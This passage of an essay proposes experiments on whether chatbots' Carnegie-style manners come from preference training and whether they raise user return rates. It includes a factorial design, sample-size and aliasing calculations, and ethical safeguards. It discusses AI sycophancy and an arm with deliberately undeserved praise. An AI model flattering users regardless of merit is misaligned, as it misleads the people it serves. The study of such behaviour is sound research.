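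However, a rise at this stage would not prove that anyone preferred the behaviour. For OLMo 3, researchers found no obvious sycophancy in the training pairs, and removing 30,000 pairs that a detector had flagged made the model only slightly less sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* offers a better explanation, based on training 15 models on replies from different pairs of AI models. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the chosen replies was, compared with the model that wrote the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the new model became. Carnegie's manners could spread in the same way, even if nobody favoured a reply for its friendliness.

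To check this, the researchers could repeat the preference training from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, using pairs whose two writers follow Carnegie's rules equally often. If the model no longer becomes more Carnegie-like, the difference between the writers probably caused the original change.

If the fine-tuned checkpoint already follows the rules as much as the DPO checkpoint does, the training claim is false for that model, and the habits must come from an earlier stage. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) suggests that models match their users' style because pretraining teaches them to continue a text consistently. This matching has nothing to do with pleasing users, though it might look like Carnegie's advice to talk about what interests the other person.

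Testing one model can't settle the question for all chatbots. A sensible next step would be to test the 13 checkpoints, from five model families, that *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) covers. Even then, commercial models may differ. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted one overused Mandarin construction and found it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters in commercial models, compared with 0 to 1.4 times in twelve open checkpoints, most of which were below the human rate of 0.9. If commercial and open models differ as much in Carnegie's habits, a test of an open model could refute the training claim even though the claim is true of ChatGPT, and only the companies can test their own checkpoints.

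### Switching the rules on and off

To test the engagement claim, the researchers run a free general chatbot and randomly give each new adult user one of 16 versions. The versions use the same model and differ only in their system prompts. For each of the six rules, the prompt contains an instruction either to follow it or to leave it out.

Each instruction should cover one rule. The warmth instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues used asked for reassurance, validation, "we" language and the tone of a trusted friend all at once, which suited a study of warmth as a whole but can't show which part causes the effect. The versions without a rule should be plain rather than cold, or the experiment will measure people's dislike of a cold chatbot. The AI rater then checks whether each instruction changed how closely the chatbot followed that rule without changing how closely it followed the other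 five.

The main outcome is whether a user voluntarily returns by starting a new conversation on a later day within a week of their first. The researchers pay nobody for returning and send no reminders. Unpaid trials of this kind are feasible in principle. *Optimizing the Context of Support to Improve Outcomes of Internet-Based Self-help* describes a plan for one with 16 versions of an online programme for depressive symptoms.

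The test counts everyone who received a version of the chatbot, including those who never wrote again. *MATRI* (2026) used this approach in a trial of a maternal health chatbot with about 30,000 users. It followed each user for 14 days after assignment and counted those who sent nothing as zero. It repeated the analysis for 7 and 30 days to check whether the results depended on the period chosen.

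### How many people it takes

Suppose that 30% of users return within a week when a rule is off, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 33%. The number of people needed in each half of the comparison is roughly:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.30 and p₂ is 0.33. The value of a is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and b is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. This gives about 3,760 people in each half, or 7,520 in total.

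But the experiment tests six rules. If none of them worked, testing each at a 5% risk would still give roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by six to correct for this raises a to 2.64 and the total to about 11,600 people, or 725 per version.

The experiment tests all six rules on the same 11,600 people, whereas six separate experiments would need 69,600 people to measure the effects as precisely. Each rule is on in eight of the versions and off in the other eight, so 5,800 people have a chatbot that uses their name and 5,800 have one that doesn't. In both halves, each of the other five rules is on for half the people, so their effects cancel out when the researchers compare the halves. The researchers can then regroup the same people by whether their chatbot praises them to test that rule. *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder*,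 the plan for a similar trial, stresses that the purpose is not to compare the 16 versions.

Removing one rule, such as using people's names, from a chatbot that follows all six would show only what that rule adds to the other five, not whether it works on its own. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) describes a similar problem in a well-known trial that compared a full therapy for depression with two reduced versions. All three included the same basic component, so the trial could show only what the other parts added to that component, not whether the component itself worked.

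### What sixteen versions can't show

Six rules that can each be on or off make 64 combinations, and the researchers choose 16 of them. These 16 versions cover every combination of asking, smiling, naming and listening. Relating is on when exactly one or all three of asking, smiling and naming are on, and praising is on when exactly one or all three of smiling, naming and listening are on. One of the resulting versions follows none of the rules and another follows all six.

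The price is that some effects become mixed together. NCSS's *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a software manual, lists them for this design. The estimate for a single rule is mixed only with the joint effects of three or more rules, which researchers usually assume to be small. But the experiment can't separate some of the joint effects of two rules:

| Joint effect | Mixed with |
|---|---|
| Asking and smiling | Naming and relating |
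| Asking and naming | Smiling and relating |
| Asking and listening | Relating and praising |
| Asking and praising | Listening and relating |
| Smiling and listening | Naming and praising |
| Smiling and praising | Naming and listening |
| Asking and relating | Smiling and naming; listening and praising |

Smiling and praising might each bring people back when used alone, but put them off when used together because the combination sounds gushing. The estimate for that row would then be negative. It is hard to see why using someone's name would spoil listening, so gushing would be the likelier explanation, but the experiment could not prove it.

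The researchers could find out by rerunning the eight versions with praise, this time without it. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, part of an engineering statistics handbook, recommends such a follow-up when only one factor's joint effects are in doubt. Alternatively, they could start with 32 versions, which is enough to separate the joint effects of all fifteen pairs of rules. This would not take more people, because each rule would still be on for half of them, but the researchers would have twice as many prompts to check. The experiment would need about four times as many people, however, to reliably detect a joint effect such as a three-point difference in how well praise works with and without smiling.

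### Deserved and undeserved praise

In the versions with praise among the 16, the chatbot praises only what the conversation gives it reason to praise, as Carnegie recommends. The researchers randomly assign another 5,800 people to eight more versions, which are the same except that the chatbot praises people whatever they have done. This brings the total to 17,400 people.

Carnegie expects flattery to fail, so he would predict that only deserved praise brings people back. If deserved and undeserved praise work equally well, people are returning for the praise, whether or not it is accurate. If only undeserved praise works, the experiment supports the critics of sycophancy rather than Carnegie. Raters would check a sample of conversations to make sure the two kinds of praise differed, because a default chatbot told to praise only good work may still praise nearly everything.

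### What would refute the engagement claim

A result that isn't statistically significant does not refute the engagement claim, since the experiment might have been too small. But with 5,800 people on each side, the margin of error for each rule is about 1.7 percentage points. If a rule has no effect, the researchers will usually be able to exclude a rise of three points. The claim fails if they can do so for all six rules, or if the rules make people less likely to return.

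If two rules work and four don't, people who claim that chatbots succeed by following Carnegie would have to say which two. Asking questions might bring users back because an unanswered question gives them something to do, not because they like the chatbot. The researchers should therefore also ask users after their first conversation how much they liked the chatbot. Carnegie promised that his rules would make people like you, which could be true even if nobody returns.

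A week is also too short to show lasting use, especially since the appeal of a friendly chatbot can fade within a month. The researchers should keep each user's version unchanged and count who is active in the fourth and eighth weeks. If 10% are still active in the fourth week, the main sample is large enough to detect a rise to about 12%. The comparison must include everyone from the first day. If it included only those who returned in the first week, a rule that brings back many half-interested people early on could wrongly appear to drive them away later.

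### Ethical limits

In this experiment, researchers try to make people use a product more, which is not necessarily good for those people. The researchers should tell participants that they are testing a chatbot whose manner varies and that the study records whether they return. They can't tell participants which version they have until the end, but they should do so then, particularly if the chatbot gave undeserved praise.

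Undeserved praise should be limited to low-stakes subjects, such as a holiday poem or a drawing, so that nobody makes a serious decision like quitting a job because of it. If a conversation turns to health, money or a crisis, the chatbot should drop its instructions about manner and give the best answer it can. The researchers would still count that user in their assigned group.

None of the six rules requires the chatbot to claim feelings, invent a past or object when someone leaves, so the prompts should forbid all three. Children should not take part. Training models to be warmer has made them less accurate, so an independent committee should compare the versions' accuracy during the trial and be able to stop any version that gives noticeably worse answers.
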